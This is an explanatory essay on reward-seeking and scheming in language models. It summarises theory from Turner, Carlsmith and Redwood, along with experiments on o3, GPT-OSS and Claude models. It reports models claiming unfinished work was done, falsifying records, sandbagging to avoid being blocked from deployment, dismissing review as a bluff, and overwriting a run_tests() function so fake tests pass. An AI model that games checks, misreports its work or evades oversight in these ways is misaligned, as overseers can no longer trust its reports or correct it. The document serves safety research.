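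Since 2022, Turner has come to consider reward optimization more likely, for three reasons. Models may have learned from their training text that clever AIs pursue reward, and may then imitate them. It also looks easy to make a language model put reward first, perhaps just by telling it to. Finally, models already know what reward is, so training can strengthen thoughts about it from the start. Turner has therefore withdrawn the argument that other aims would form first.

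Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer by itself. To count as a counterexample, a model would have to choose reward over the task more than 70% of the time in varied situations, without instructions or demonstrations that taught it to. It would also have to interfere with the reward signal itself, so gaming every test wouldn't be enough.

Several readers objected in comments on the post. One argued that models like OpenAI's o3 do try to "solve the task", sometimes in strange ways that training never rewarded, and that their idea of solving it is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended. If that tendency grew, it could make models unsafe for much the same reasons as a desire for reward would.

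Another reader questioned whether the distinction matters, since a model that does whatever an untampered reward function would score highly acts just like a true reward optimizer unless it can reach the number in the computer's memory. Someone replied that the distinction affects developers' plans, because if they were confident that a model pursued the reward itself, they could worry less about which goal it had learned and more about protecting the reward function from interference.

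It can also be unclear whether an AI is tampering with its reward or using a trick to complete the task. One commenter described an AI that was supposed to make a function run faster and instead overwrote the timer so that it returned zero, which could count as either. Another commenter preferred to treat the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera.

*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* (2023) accepts a narrower version of Turner's claim, that current training methods don't necessarily produce a system that acts to maximize its reward function. But it points out that capabilities researchers are trying to build systems that do. If one method falls short, they will presumably look for another.

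Turner's distinction is sound, and the experiments with shortcuts don't show that any model valued the reward signal for its own sake. But many behaviors fall between hard-coding out of habit and overwriting the reward. For example, a model can work out what its grader will accept and do that without interfering with the signal. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking includes such a model, while Turner's definition of a reward optimizer may not.

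### Reward now or something later

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of AI that would both try to score well. One wants reward on the current episode as an end in itself. The other, which he calls a schemer, wants something that comes later, such as power, and tries to score well because it expects its developers to change or discard it otherwise.

An AI may also do what its training rewards without pursuing reward at all, either as an end or as a means. If a developer rewards an AI for collecting gold coins, it may come to want gold coins. If coins were the only gold objects in training, it may instead want gold in general, and go for a gold cupcake when one is easier to reach. In both cases it collects coins without thinking about how anybody will score it. Carlsmith compares this to an engineer who is trying to build a good product rather than get a good performance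 review.

An AI that wanted as much reward as possible over all time, rather than only in the current episode, might give up some reward now to gain control over how people score it later. It would still value reward as an end, but reward in the current episode would be only a means, so Carlsmith would class it as a schemer if it sought power to get more reward later.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* divides these motives further. It argues that anyone who finds it plausible that an AI would pursue reward should also expect AIs that pursue something close to reward. Training often reinforces each action according to its return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards counting for less:

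$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. An AI might care only about the return on the action it is taking now. When an episode has a single reward at the end, as is standard for language models, this AI behaves just like one that wants reward on the episode. The two behave differently when rewards come at several points, because an action can then affect its own return and the episode's total reward differently.

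An AI might also want influence over how the deployed model behaves as an end in itself. It would give up reward whenever taking it would make developers less likely to deploy the model in its current form. It would therefore act much like an AI with a long-term plan, even though it has no further goal.

### Why one training run can favour several motives

The behavioural selection model, by Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, explains why training might not distinguish between these motives. Mallen uses "motivation" for any pattern within an AI that favours actions it predicts will lead to some outcome. The term describes how the AI behaves and doesn't imply human-like desires.

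Training a coding model links a series of outcomes. The model's program passes the tests, which earns reward. The reward strengthens the patterns that produced the program, which gives them more influence over the deployed model, and that influence has consequences in the world. A pattern can aim at any of these outcomes and still produce the same program. One might aim to pass tests, another to get reward, and another to bring about something years later. If each earns the maximum reward, they are equally fit in Mallen's terms.

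The intended motive is equally fit only if the reward is accurate. Suppose 5% of the tests wrongly reject correct programs. An AI that always writes correct programs gets an average reward of 0.95, while one that does whatever passes gets 1. Under the exponentiated-gradient rule with a learning rate of 0.5, each step adds 0.025 to the log-odds of the motive to pass. If this motive produces 1% of outputs at first, it will produce half of them after about 184 steps. With accurate tests, the difference in reward is zero and the odds don't change. The odds between wanting to pass tests, wanting reward and wanting later power don't change in either case, because all three lead to a reward of 1.

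Something other than reward must then determine which of several equally high-scoring motives develops, and Mallen suggests several possibilities. A single aim that works everywhere may be simpler for a network to represent than many separate habits. Schemers can have any of a vast number of long-term goals, which might make training likelier to find one of them. But habits are quicker than reasoning about distant consequences, and pretraining may have made the intended motive familiar. Because these considerations favor different motives, the model doesn't give a firm forecast.

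*Fitness-Seekers* adds an argument against expecting scheming. A schemer needs the ability to remember that reward is only a means and to notice when to stop pursuing it. If this ability never affects the AI's actions during training, it may disappear, leaving an AI that wants reward for its own sake. Similarly, people who start a job for the money could end up caring about the job itself. An AI that regularly uses its long-term plan won't lose the ability.

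Mallen uses the term "kludge" for a patchwork of habits that together earn high reward. Training may introduce a task that none of these habits suit, but an AI that reasons about reward can work out what to do, so training would strengthen that reasoning. Turner similarly suggested in a 2022 essay that training on many different tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward, because they are useful in all of them. But if developers use only a few types of grader, a few habits may be enough to earn high reward.

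Mallen also stresses that real training doesn't push AIs to get the maximum reward. Current models miss many shortcuts that would earn reward because they never try them. Developers also test models before release, and may reject one that openly pursues reward but miss one that hides its aims. A motive that earns high reward in training can therefore still be absent from the released model.

### What each motive predicts

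The following predictions are inferences from these accounts, not experimental results. They assume that all four AIs start with the same abilities and train on the same programming tasks.

| Kind of policy | Skills it acquires | Where it shows them | If the score changes or disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended motive (wants the program to work) | Whatever makes programs work | Wherever it recognises the task, checked or not | Keeps writing working programs until further training changes it |
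| Habits (does what earned reward before) | The routines that training rewarded, including any shortcuts | Wherever the situation resembles training | Keeps following the old routines until further training changes them |
| Reward as an end | Whatever raises the score, including predicting what a grader will accept | Where it expects a grade | Adapts once it learns of a new score; without a score, its behaviour is hard to predict |
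| Reward as a means | The same, along with judging when good scores help its later goal | Wherever good work serves that goal, which may include ungraded work | Follows a new score while this helps; without a score, acts on its own goal |

Suppose the developers stop testing the sorting function and instead reward short programs, even ones that don't sort. If they announce this but do no further training, an AI that wants reward will hand in the shortest program it can. An AI with a long-term goal will probably do the same if it expects a low score to lead to retraining. An AI that wants the program to work will still write a proper sort, and so will one that does so out of habit. The announcement can therefore separate AIs that follow the grader from AIs that don't, though an obedient AI might also write a short program if it took the announcement as an instruction.

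An AI's behavior is harder to predict when there is no score. An AI that wants reward on the episode might have no reason to do anything in particular. But *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that it could act as though it were still in training, since it can only get reward if it is. Developers might also keep training it while people use it, in which case the reward would never disappear. Such an AI might do good work for users even though it doesn't care about them.

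An AI that treats reward as a means might do even better work for users, because mistakes could lead its developers to withdraw it. Good work on unchecked tasks therefore doesn't prove that an AI has the intended motive. Poor work doesn't require a bad motive either, since an AI that wants its programs to work may lack the skill.

Real models probably combine several motives. A model might follow habits on familiar programming tasks, think about its grader on strange ones, and try to be helpful in conversation. If so, the table is more useful for predicting what a model will do in a given setting than for classifying models.

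### How motive affects which skills an AI learns

If two AIs write the same program, the verifier gives them the same reward, whatever their aims. This suggests that motive mostly determines where an AI uses a skill and has little effect on whether it learns the skill. CoinRun supports this, because the agent learned to cross levels as competently as the task required while pursuing the wrong aim.

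Two AIs may write the same sorting program and get the same reward, though one aims to produce a working function and the other aims to get reward. Training makes the program more likely by changing the computations that produced it, so in each AI it strengthens the ability to sort along with the AI's existing aim. Training can therefore entrench either aim, even though equal reward means it doesn't favour one over the other.

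The main exception is that motive affects what an AI tries, and training can only reinforce what the AI tries. Suppose an AI that wants a working function checks it on unusual lists in 20% of attempts, while an AI that only wants to pass the ten tests does so in 0.1%. If this check turns a fail into a pass one time in ten, then over 1,000 attempts the first AI will be rewarded because it checked about 20 times, and the second probably never. The first would learn to check its work much sooner, even with the same reward function.

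An AI that wants reward might gain other skills this way. It has more reason to examine the tests, so it would find more of their flaws, and each successful exploit would make the next more likely. It might also learn general skills faster if it searches harder for anything that raises the score. Turner's robot is an example of the opposite effect. It avoids pressing its own reward button, so training never reinforces pressing it.

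An AI with a long-term goal might avoid trying a behavior it didn't want training to reinforce, and so fail to learn a skill within its reach. But this requires the AI to know what its training is doing and to keep avoiding the behavior despite losing reward, so it is less certain than the effect of ordinary differences in effort.

An AI's motive may matter most when good work and work that only looks good earn the same reward. An AI that cares about the score has no reason to look for better methods that earn no extra reward, but one that cares about the result may keep looking for them.

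### When the reward treats a means as an end

In the game with keys and chests, the reward function was right, but the agent learned to value the means. Marklund and colleagues study a reward function that rewards a means to what people want. An AI can then learn to value exactly what it is rewarded for and still do the wrong thing.

In one hypothetical example, an assistant sees a woman called Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If the assistant wrongly concludes that she likes them, it will cook more vegetables when it should have looked for healthier ice cream.

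A small mistake of this kind can ruin the outcome. Their main example has three states: an ordinary state with a reward of 0, an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward. From the ordinary state, the AI has a small chance of reaching the intermediate state at each step. From the intermediate state, it can stay put or move on to the goal, after which it returns to the start.

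Suppose the goal gives a reward of 100 and the chance of leaving the ordinary state is 1% per step. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Staying in the intermediate state earns −1 per step, the worst result possible. If the designers instead give the intermediate state a reward of 5, because it leads to the goal, an AI that stays there gets 5 per step, while one that keeps completing the round gets only about 1.03. An AI that maximizes this reward will therefore stay one step short of the goal.

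Marklund and colleagues describe the error as a mixture of the true reward r and the value V, which measures how much better than average the future looks from each state. Leaving aside a change of scale, the mistaken reward is

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V$$

where β is the degree of confusion between means and ends. They prove that even a small fixed β leads to the worst outcome if the goal's reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the ordinary state is small enough. With the numbers above, a β of just over 2% is enough.

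Designers may make this mistake on purpose, because rewarding progress helps an AI learn faster. It can also arise when an AI learns a reward function from people's choices. People tend to prefer a step that leads somewhere good, even if the step is unpleasant. Marklund and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions about those choices, a common learning method learns the value of each state instead of its reward.

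Something like this happened in the game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must cross a ladder to get a key. An agent that had learned its reward function from people climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. It earns reward when a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, which is a step towards recovery. Curing the patient would end the reward, so the therapist might keep asking the patient to resist for a minute and never build up to longer periods.

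Such a reward also limits which skills the AI learns. The agent on the ladder practises climbing a lot but never practises using the key. An AI that understood what its designers wanted might go for the key anyway, but the reward would then train it to return to the ladder. Here the error in the reward matters more than whether the AI pursues reward, habits or a distant goal, since training favours the same behaviour in each case.

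### When the difference between end and means matters

Developers often need to know only whether an AI's behaviour depends on its grader. Suppose a company plans to use a coding model on work that nobody will review. If the model writes careful code when it expects a review and careless code when it doesn't, its test scores will overstate how useful it will be. The company doesn't need to know whether the model pursues reward for its own sake or to protect a long-term plan. Researchers can test for this dependence directly, for example by making the grader's preference conflict with another authority's, as OpenAI has done.

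The difference matters more when an AI could gain by giving up reward. An AI that wants reward on the current episode should take an easy reward even if doing so reveals its motive. An AI with a long-term goal may refuse the reward to avoid suspicion. Refusing such a reward in a test is therefore better evidence that an AI isn't seeking reward on the current episode than that it has no long-term goal.

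An AI's reason for pursuing reward also affects which remedies would work. If it wants reward for its own sake, more accurate grading should improve its behaviour wherever it expects a grade. The same grading might make an AI with a long-term goal behave just as well, but only until it saw a better way to achieve that goal. Developers would then need to worry about rare opportunities to act unobserved, even if the AI behaved well in ordinary use.

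It matters less often whether an AI wants the reward signal itself or only what normally produces it. An AI that can't reach the signal will usually act the same way either way. If it can reach the code that calculates its reward, developers need to protect that code as well as the tests.

### Looking successful on work that is hard to check

Current models sometimes behave as if they were trying to appear successful. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research describes months of work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large or difficult tasks, the models often left parts undone, said they had finished, and downplayed or omitted problems. This was most common when a program couldn't easily check the work.

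In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program handled simultaneous tasks. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. The model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the program compatible with older code. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the change, it answered that it had not.

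Greenblatt calls this pattern apparent-success-seeking and considers it similar to reward-seeking, except that the AI pursues the appearance of success instead of reward. But Greenblatt doesn't think the models have one coherent aim of this kind, and attributes much of the behaviour to habits that did well in training, along with excuses the models may themselves believe. That puts the behaviour closer to the second row of the table than to the third.

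There are several possible explanations, and more than one could be true:

- **Limited ability.** The model may not realise that its work is incomplete, or may not understand what a vague task requires.
- **Mistaken rewards.** Graders in training may have missed skipped steps and rewarded a confident summary. Greenblatt suspects that this is the main cause.
- **Limited context.** A model can handle only so much text at once. If running out of room meant failure in training, it may have learned to finish early.
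- **Attention to the grader.** The model may put in effort only where it expects somebody to notice.

Limited ability can't easily explain every case. When Greenblatt asked a model whether it had followed all the instructions, it would typically answer immediately that it hadn't. He also reports that a model displayed obviously flawed data without comment, but identified the problem as soon as he asked whether there were any issues. However, a direct question may prompt a check that the model would not otherwise have made, so these answers don't prove that the model had already detected the problem.

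The point at which the models stopped working suggests that limited context is part of the explanation. Opus 4.5 often stopped shortly before it ran out of context. Opus 4.6 can handle a million tokens, five times as many, and it tended to start skipping work later, at perhaps 500,000 to 700,000. That is still well short of its limit, so running low on context wouldn't explain it by itself. Greenblatt got better results by dividing tasks into smaller parts and giving them to fresh copies of the model. That would help with limited context, but it would also make the tasks easier.

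The models' behaviour also seemed to depend on who commented on their work. When an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, they often made up excuses, such as a shortage of time when there was no time limit. They responded much better when a human user only hinted that something was missing. They may have cared more about a person's judgement, or they may just have learned to follow users' instructions more closely than other models' suggestions.

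Greenblatt describes a related problem on conceptual and writing tasks, where the models seemed to barely try. He thinks the causes are partly separate. One possibility is that training gave the models little useful reward for such work, so they never learned to do it well. If so, expecting an expert review wouldn't improve their essays much.

These are one user's observations, and Greenblatt notes that the work was unusually difficult and often ran for long periods without supervision. He had heard that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, oversold its work less. Some results are evidence against determined deception. The models seldom denied what they had done when someone asked directly, and Greenblatt hadn't seen Anthropic's models tell a clear and obviously intentional lie.

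Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour would become much less of a problem within a year on tasks of similar relative difficulty, and about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. He thought the behaviour was very likely to persist on work so hard to check that experts often disagree about it. Developers have a strong commercial reason to fix failures that customers notice, but a grader that can't tell whether work is good will keep rewarding work that looks good.

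## How to test whether behaviour follows the grader

Researchers can test whether a model's behaviour follows its grader by changing what the model believes about the grader and seeing whether its behaviour changes too. A good score doesn't show this, since a model can earn it either by caring about the task or by trying to please the grader. Even in a test of honesty, a model may keep a promise only because it thinks somebody is scoring its honesty.

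### What written reasoning can show

Some models mention graders in their written reasoning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a late training checkpoint of o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

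Such reasoning is evidence about motive, but models don't always write it down. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about a grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at a grader in 39–42%, so some transcripts contained such actions without the explicit reasoning. Similarly, when Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity, it found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

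A model can also write about a grader without acting on what it wrote. The o3 checkpoints often wrote about many theories of who might be judging them, and it was hard to tell which theory, if any, determined the answer.

### How often a model reasoned about grading

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, March 2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya counted how often a model reasoned about grading at different stages of training. They studied part of o3's reinforcement learning, before the model had any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario in the prompt.

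Some of the tests measured alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. On these tests, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had never trained on such tasks. It never wrote this on tests of ability, but metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning can't fully explain the rise, because on one test metagaming increased while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

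The model also began to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it. A search for "grader" would have missed some cases, and the researchers noticed these words only after a lot of reading by hand.

More metagaming didn't always mean worse behaviour. On one test, the model reasoned about a growing range of possible rewards during training, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started.

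OpenAI then gave o3 further training, including safety training, before releasing it. The effect on metagaming varied greatly between tests:

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An impossible coding task that the model may falsely claim to have finished | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given | not given |
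| Records that the model may falsify to avoid a penalty | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Questions that the model may answer badly on purpose, because a high score would block its deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

The apparent success in the second row may be real, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that the model could instead have learned to stop writing down its metagaming, and they can't yet tell which happened.

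### Putting the conflict in the prompt

The request for an odd number comes from a toy environment in which a hint about reward contradicts the user's instruction. When researchers varied the wording, the late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released model. The late checkpoint sometimes followed it even when the prompt said that doing so would be misaligned, or that people would review every such case. In some of these cases, it reasoned that the threat of review was a bluff.

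Some of this may be confusion about whether the author meant the instruction or the hint that contradicts it. That confusion should mostly disappear when the prompt explains what the author wants, so it can't easily account for the cases that remained.

Højmark and colleagues tried a more systematic version. Their prompts said that the grader preferred one style of code and that the user or the developer preferred another. Both o3 checkpoints tended to favour the grader's style, but how strongly they did so depended on where in the prompt the conflict appeared. The late checkpoint didn't consistently favour it more than the early one.

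GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, was even less consistent. In one arrangement, it favoured the grader over users by 40 points and over OpenAI's leadership by 19. When a short label was added that encouraged it to think about the purpose of the task, it instead favoured users over the grader by 5 points and the leadership over the grader by 9. In some transcripts, the model suspected a trap and deliberately chose against the grader.

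The researchers conclude that a prompt can reveal reward-seeking but can't measure how much of it there is. Their argument is partly circular, because one reason they distrust the prompts is that the prompts didn't show the expected rise during training. The reversal in GPT-5.5 is a better reason, since it doesn't depend on expecting a particular checkpoint to score higher.

### Changing what the model believes

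Their main method, published in July 2026 by a team from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, leaves the conflict out of the prompt. It teaches the model about the grader through further training on realistic but fictional documents. The documents concern choices of coding style that make no difference to whether a program works. For example, a Python program can build a list of squares with a loop or with a shorter form called a list comprehension:

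```
# a loop
squares = []
for n in numbers:
    squares.append(n * n)

# a list comprehension
squares = [n * n for n in numbers]
```

The method has four steps:

1. The researchers describe a world in which OpenAI's automatic graders give higher scores to comprehensions, and another in which a different authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, insists on loops.
2. A language model expands each description into about 4,600 documents, including blog posts, news articles, internal memos and academic papers.
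3. The researchers train one copy of the model on both sets of documents together. They train a second copy on documents that reverse the preferences, so that the grader wants loops and the leadership wants comprehensions.
4. Both copies do the same programming tasks, with no mention of these preferences in the prompt, and the researchers count how often each copy uses comprehensions.

The documents describe what each authority prefers but never show an AI acting on those preferences. If they did, the model might simply imitate that AI.

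The grader gap is the difference between the two copies:

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

R is the share of outputs that use feature f, in this case comprehensions. G stands for the grader and D for the other authority, and the subscripts show which of them prefers the feature and which prefers its opposite. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its outputs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 points and the model is following the grader. If the figures are reversed, the gap is −40 and the model is following the other authority. The gap should be near zero if the model ignores both, but also if it has failed to learn what the documents say.

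The second authority is necessary because a model may infer one party's wishes from another's. If it learns only that graders like comprehensions, it may reasonably guess that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake. Early experiments with a single authority had this problem. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership supported the law, and started writing them.

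Percentage points can also understate a change when a feature is already very common or very rare, so the researchers mostly report differences in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of using the feature. On this scale, the gap between 30% and 70% is 1.69, and the gap between 95% and 99% is almost as large, at 1.65. The main trend was the same on both scales.

### What happened during o3's training

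Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from the same o3 run, all from before safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three choices of style and every pairing of four authorities: graders, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The EU law served as a control, since there is little reason for it to affect how a model codes.

The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early checkpoint to the late one in all three pairings of the grader with another authority. The researchers put the probability of an increase at 1.000 for each of these pairings. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less.

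That figure accounts only for chance variation in the outputs. Each rate comes from a single trained copy, and another copy might behave somewhat differently. When they retrained one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates ranged only from 82% to 86%, but those five copies shared more than four-fifths of their documents.

The increase also varied by task. It was clear on short Python problems but less certain on a set of longer programming exercises, where the probability of an increase was between 60% and 81%, depending on which authority opposed the grader. On coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the grader's lead over users was more likely to have fallen than risen.

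A larger gap might mean that the late checkpoint gave more weight to graders' preferences, or that it thought of them more readily. The trained copies' reasoning mentioned the grader's preference far more often than anyone else's. In one transcript, a model mentioned that the grader wanted single quotation marks, but not that the leadership wanted double ones, and it used single marks. It may therefore never have weighed the two preferences against each other.

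The researchers tried to rule this out by counting only outputs in which the model correctly recalled a preference in its reasoning. The gap still grew, but on ten of the 14 sets of tasks this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's outputs. It also kept outputs in which the model recalled only one of the two preferences, so it doesn't isolate cases in which the model considered both. The gap is therefore better read as the grader's total influence on the model, including its influence on what the model thinks about. That still fits the researchers' definition of reward-seeking, which requires only that beliefs about the grader guide behaviour.

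### When honesty depends on the grader

The same method can test behaviour that matters more than coding style. In one task, the model can finish a program only by using a particular editing tool, but it has to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. One copy learned from documents that graders reward finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

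| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing the task changed little. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour a lot, even though the same documents said that the leadership wanted the task finished. The model's honesty depended on its belief about the grader, and a different belief could presumably make it dishonest.

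A second test, in which the model could falsify records, also found a small gap early in training and a large one later. Both tests resemble the situations in the documents, which describe rules that interfere with a task, so they don't show whether beliefs about graders would affect honesty in a very different setting, such as a conversation about a user's health.

### Checking the method on models with known aims

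Nobody knows what o3 was aiming for, so the researchers also tested the method on models whose aims they had chosen. They trained three versions of GPT-OSS-120b, one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please every time. For instance, the version trained to please graders favoured them over users by 81 points in its use of comprehensions.

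On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to its training, which had to overcome the original GPT-OSS-120b's existing preference for graders. The training did shift the model towards users, so the method detected the direction of the change even where it identified the wrong authority.

Redwood Research supplied a more independent check: two models it had trained to exploit flaws in coding tasks. The average gap in the use of comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original GPT-OSS-120b to 86 in the version trained to reward hack. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. This matches Redwood's impression that the training had affected GPT-OSS more strongly. However, the documents concerned OpenAI's graders and leadership, which may be less relevant to Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot,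 so the difference between the two models is harder to interpret than the rise within each.

Højmark and colleagues take the result as a sign that the models learned a broad tendency to satisfy graders, because the documents never mentioned the exploits from training. Yudelson and Ivanov found mostly specific tricks in models of the same two types. Both conclusions could be right, because a model can adopt a style it believes graders like without searching every new task for a way to cheat.

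### Whether the model wants the score or what follows from it

The grader gap doesn't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or for something else it brings, such as avoiding retraining. To tell these motives apart, a test would have to separate the score from its consequences. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* points out that an AI that only wants a high score from a grader would be easy to satisfy, because developers could give it that score without changing the model that people use. An AI that wanted the score only as a way to influence the deployed model would care little about a score that left that model unchanged.

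Researchers could build this difference into the contrastive method. They would teach one pair of copies that scores decide how developers retrain the model, and another pair that nobody uses the scores. They would then measure the grader gap in each pair. If the gap disappeared in the second pair, that would suggest the model wanted the score as a means to something else. A gap that remained would be harder to interpret, since it could reflect a desire for approval or just a habit of doing what graders like.

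One experiment by Schoen and Nitishinskaya comes close to this. In one version, they told the model that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment, and in the other, that scoring below it would. The model's reasoning about being in an evaluation increased during training only in the first version. The consequences of the score clearly mattered, but a penalty for good answers is odd enough to make a model suspicious whatever its aims.

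The released o3 took misaligned actions in 10.8% of samples on the version that penalised high scores, seemingly in part out of concern about deployment or losing abilities. A model that pursued the highest score for its own sake would have no reason to answer badly. But o3 might have been acting on the possibility of a second, hidden grader that would reward bad answers.

Another possibility is an "honest test", which gives an AI an incentive to reveal its motive. Redwood Research expects such tests to expose a simple reward-seeker, at least at first, but warns that AIs with related motives may behave differently. The results could also be ambiguous. In the toy environment, a model that follows a forbidden hint may want reward so much that it doesn't mind being found out. It may also think that nobody will check, or that its developers secretly want it to follow the hint. O3's late checkpoint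 produced both of these last two kinds of reasoning. An AI with a long-term goal might also take the reward if it expected no serious consequences.

### Whether graded tasks are a special case

A critic of this research, who regularly uses GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, agrees that models sometimes pursue grades ruthlessly but says they rarely do so in ordinary work. According to Højmark and colleagues, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it tested in the same setup. The critic argues that if the model treated every request that way, it would be nearly useless, because it would keep looking for answer keys that don't exist. Instead, it gives good advice on software design, which has no answer key and no obvious way to cheat.

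The critic suggests that models learn to recognise graded episodes, such as self-contained tasks with a clear measure of success, and behave differently in them. The critic also distinguishes habits from the flexible pursuit of reward. A model pursuing a goal should change its approach when it learns that the approach isn't working, but Claude Fable 5 tends to keep using stylistic tricks that graders in training presumably liked, even after a user has convinced it that they don't work. The critic thinks most faults in everyday use, including the ones Greenblatt described, are habits of this kind.

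The critic reports that Claude pursues a numerical score at the expense of everything else, but does much better work when the same criteria are written as a description of what the user wants. The critic hasn't tested this systematically.

A separate objection concerns the idea of metagaming. Two people could write the same prompt, one hoping the model won't think about grading and the other expecting it to consider how they will judge the result. The model has to think about the prompt's author to work out which of them wrote it, and that may already count as metagaming.

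One of the researchers replied that the study had described metagaming as useful reasoning that is not harmful in itself, and agreed that the definition needs work. But some cases seem clear, such as when a model decides not to cheat because of a monitor the task never mentioned. The researcher also thought the critic relied too much on personal experience, since Greenblatt and others see cheating in ordinary coding work. Good software design may also come from graded training, because developers can have a model grade designs against written criteria. The critic called the contrastive experiments interesting and agreed that models adapt to what they think graders want, but said the point was how much this depends on context.

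Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as something that varies with context, so the disagreement narrows to which contexts bring it out and how common they are. The o3 results count somewhat against the idea that only obvious tests bring it out, because the gap grew even on plain requests that didn't mention a score, such as one for a function that picks out the names beginning with A. But such requests look more like exam questions than like a normal day's programming.

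Supervision may matter as well. Another reader of the exchange noted that graded tasks usually run for a long time with nobody watching, as Greenblatt's agents did, while most users check on a model often. An experiment could give a model the same job with and without a score, and with and without frequent check-ins, to find out whether the score or the check-ins change its behaviour.

### From training checkpoints to released models

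The o3 results come from one training run of an older model, before the safety training that the released version received. They are good evidence that this kind of training can increase reward-seeking, but they don't show how much reward-seeking remains in a released model. The metagaming figures suggest that later training can greatly reduce such behaviour on one test and increase it on another.

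There is less evidence on released models. The original GPT-OSS-120b, a released model, had an average gap of 33 points in the use of comprehensions, which shows that the tendency isn't limited to unfinished checkpoints. The original Kimi K2.5 had a gap of almost zero, but the documents were about another company.

Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 reasoned about graders more as training went on, often without writing that reasoning down. Suppressing the model's internal representation of a grader lowered its reward in training. Anthropic also found that this representation was less active in ordinary use, which fits the critic's view. Suppressing it mostly changed style and presentation, and Anthropic saw no serious increase in misbehaviour.

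Metagaming also seems rare in everyday use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns in another sample. These rates count only reasoning that the model wrote down and the researchers' filter caught, so they give little evidence of how often beliefs about a grader affect behaviour without appearing in the written reasoning.

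Applying the contrastive method to more models would help, but a low result would be hard to trust. The researchers had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and a new model might show no gap only because the training had failed to instil the beliefs. A more capable model might also detect that the documents are false. This seems rare so far. In a search of about 80,000 outputs, the researchers found one that raised the possibility that the information was a deliberate distraction.

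The documents are public, so others can repeat the test on any model with downloadable weights. Tracking reward-seeking through a training run, as was done with o3, also requires intermediate checkpoints, which developers rarely share.

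## Training designs that make the skill pay better than the shortcut

Training favours a skill over a shortcut when the skill earns more reward on average. Developers can arrange this by improving the scoring check, or by penalising or discarding outputs that a monitor flags as shortcuts. They can also change the range of training material, or change the instructions the model sees during training, which affects what it learns from shortcuts that go undetected.

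The most direct approach is to improve the check. Helff and colleagues' renaming verifier did this for the train puzzles, and stronger graders did it for answers scored against rubrics. But developers can only fix flaws they know about.

### Penalising or discarding shortcuts

A benchmark from December 2025 compared ways of dealing with a flaw that stays in place. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 992 LeetCode programming problems and told it that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its program. They didn't tell it that it could write its own version, which would replace the real one:

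```
def run_tests():
    print("All tests passed")
```

Before training, the model tried to replace the tests in only 0.09% of its outputs. In every run without an intervention, it discovered this trick within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, the trained models relied on it for 79% of new problems. On another 14%, they solved the problem correctly but still replaced the tests.

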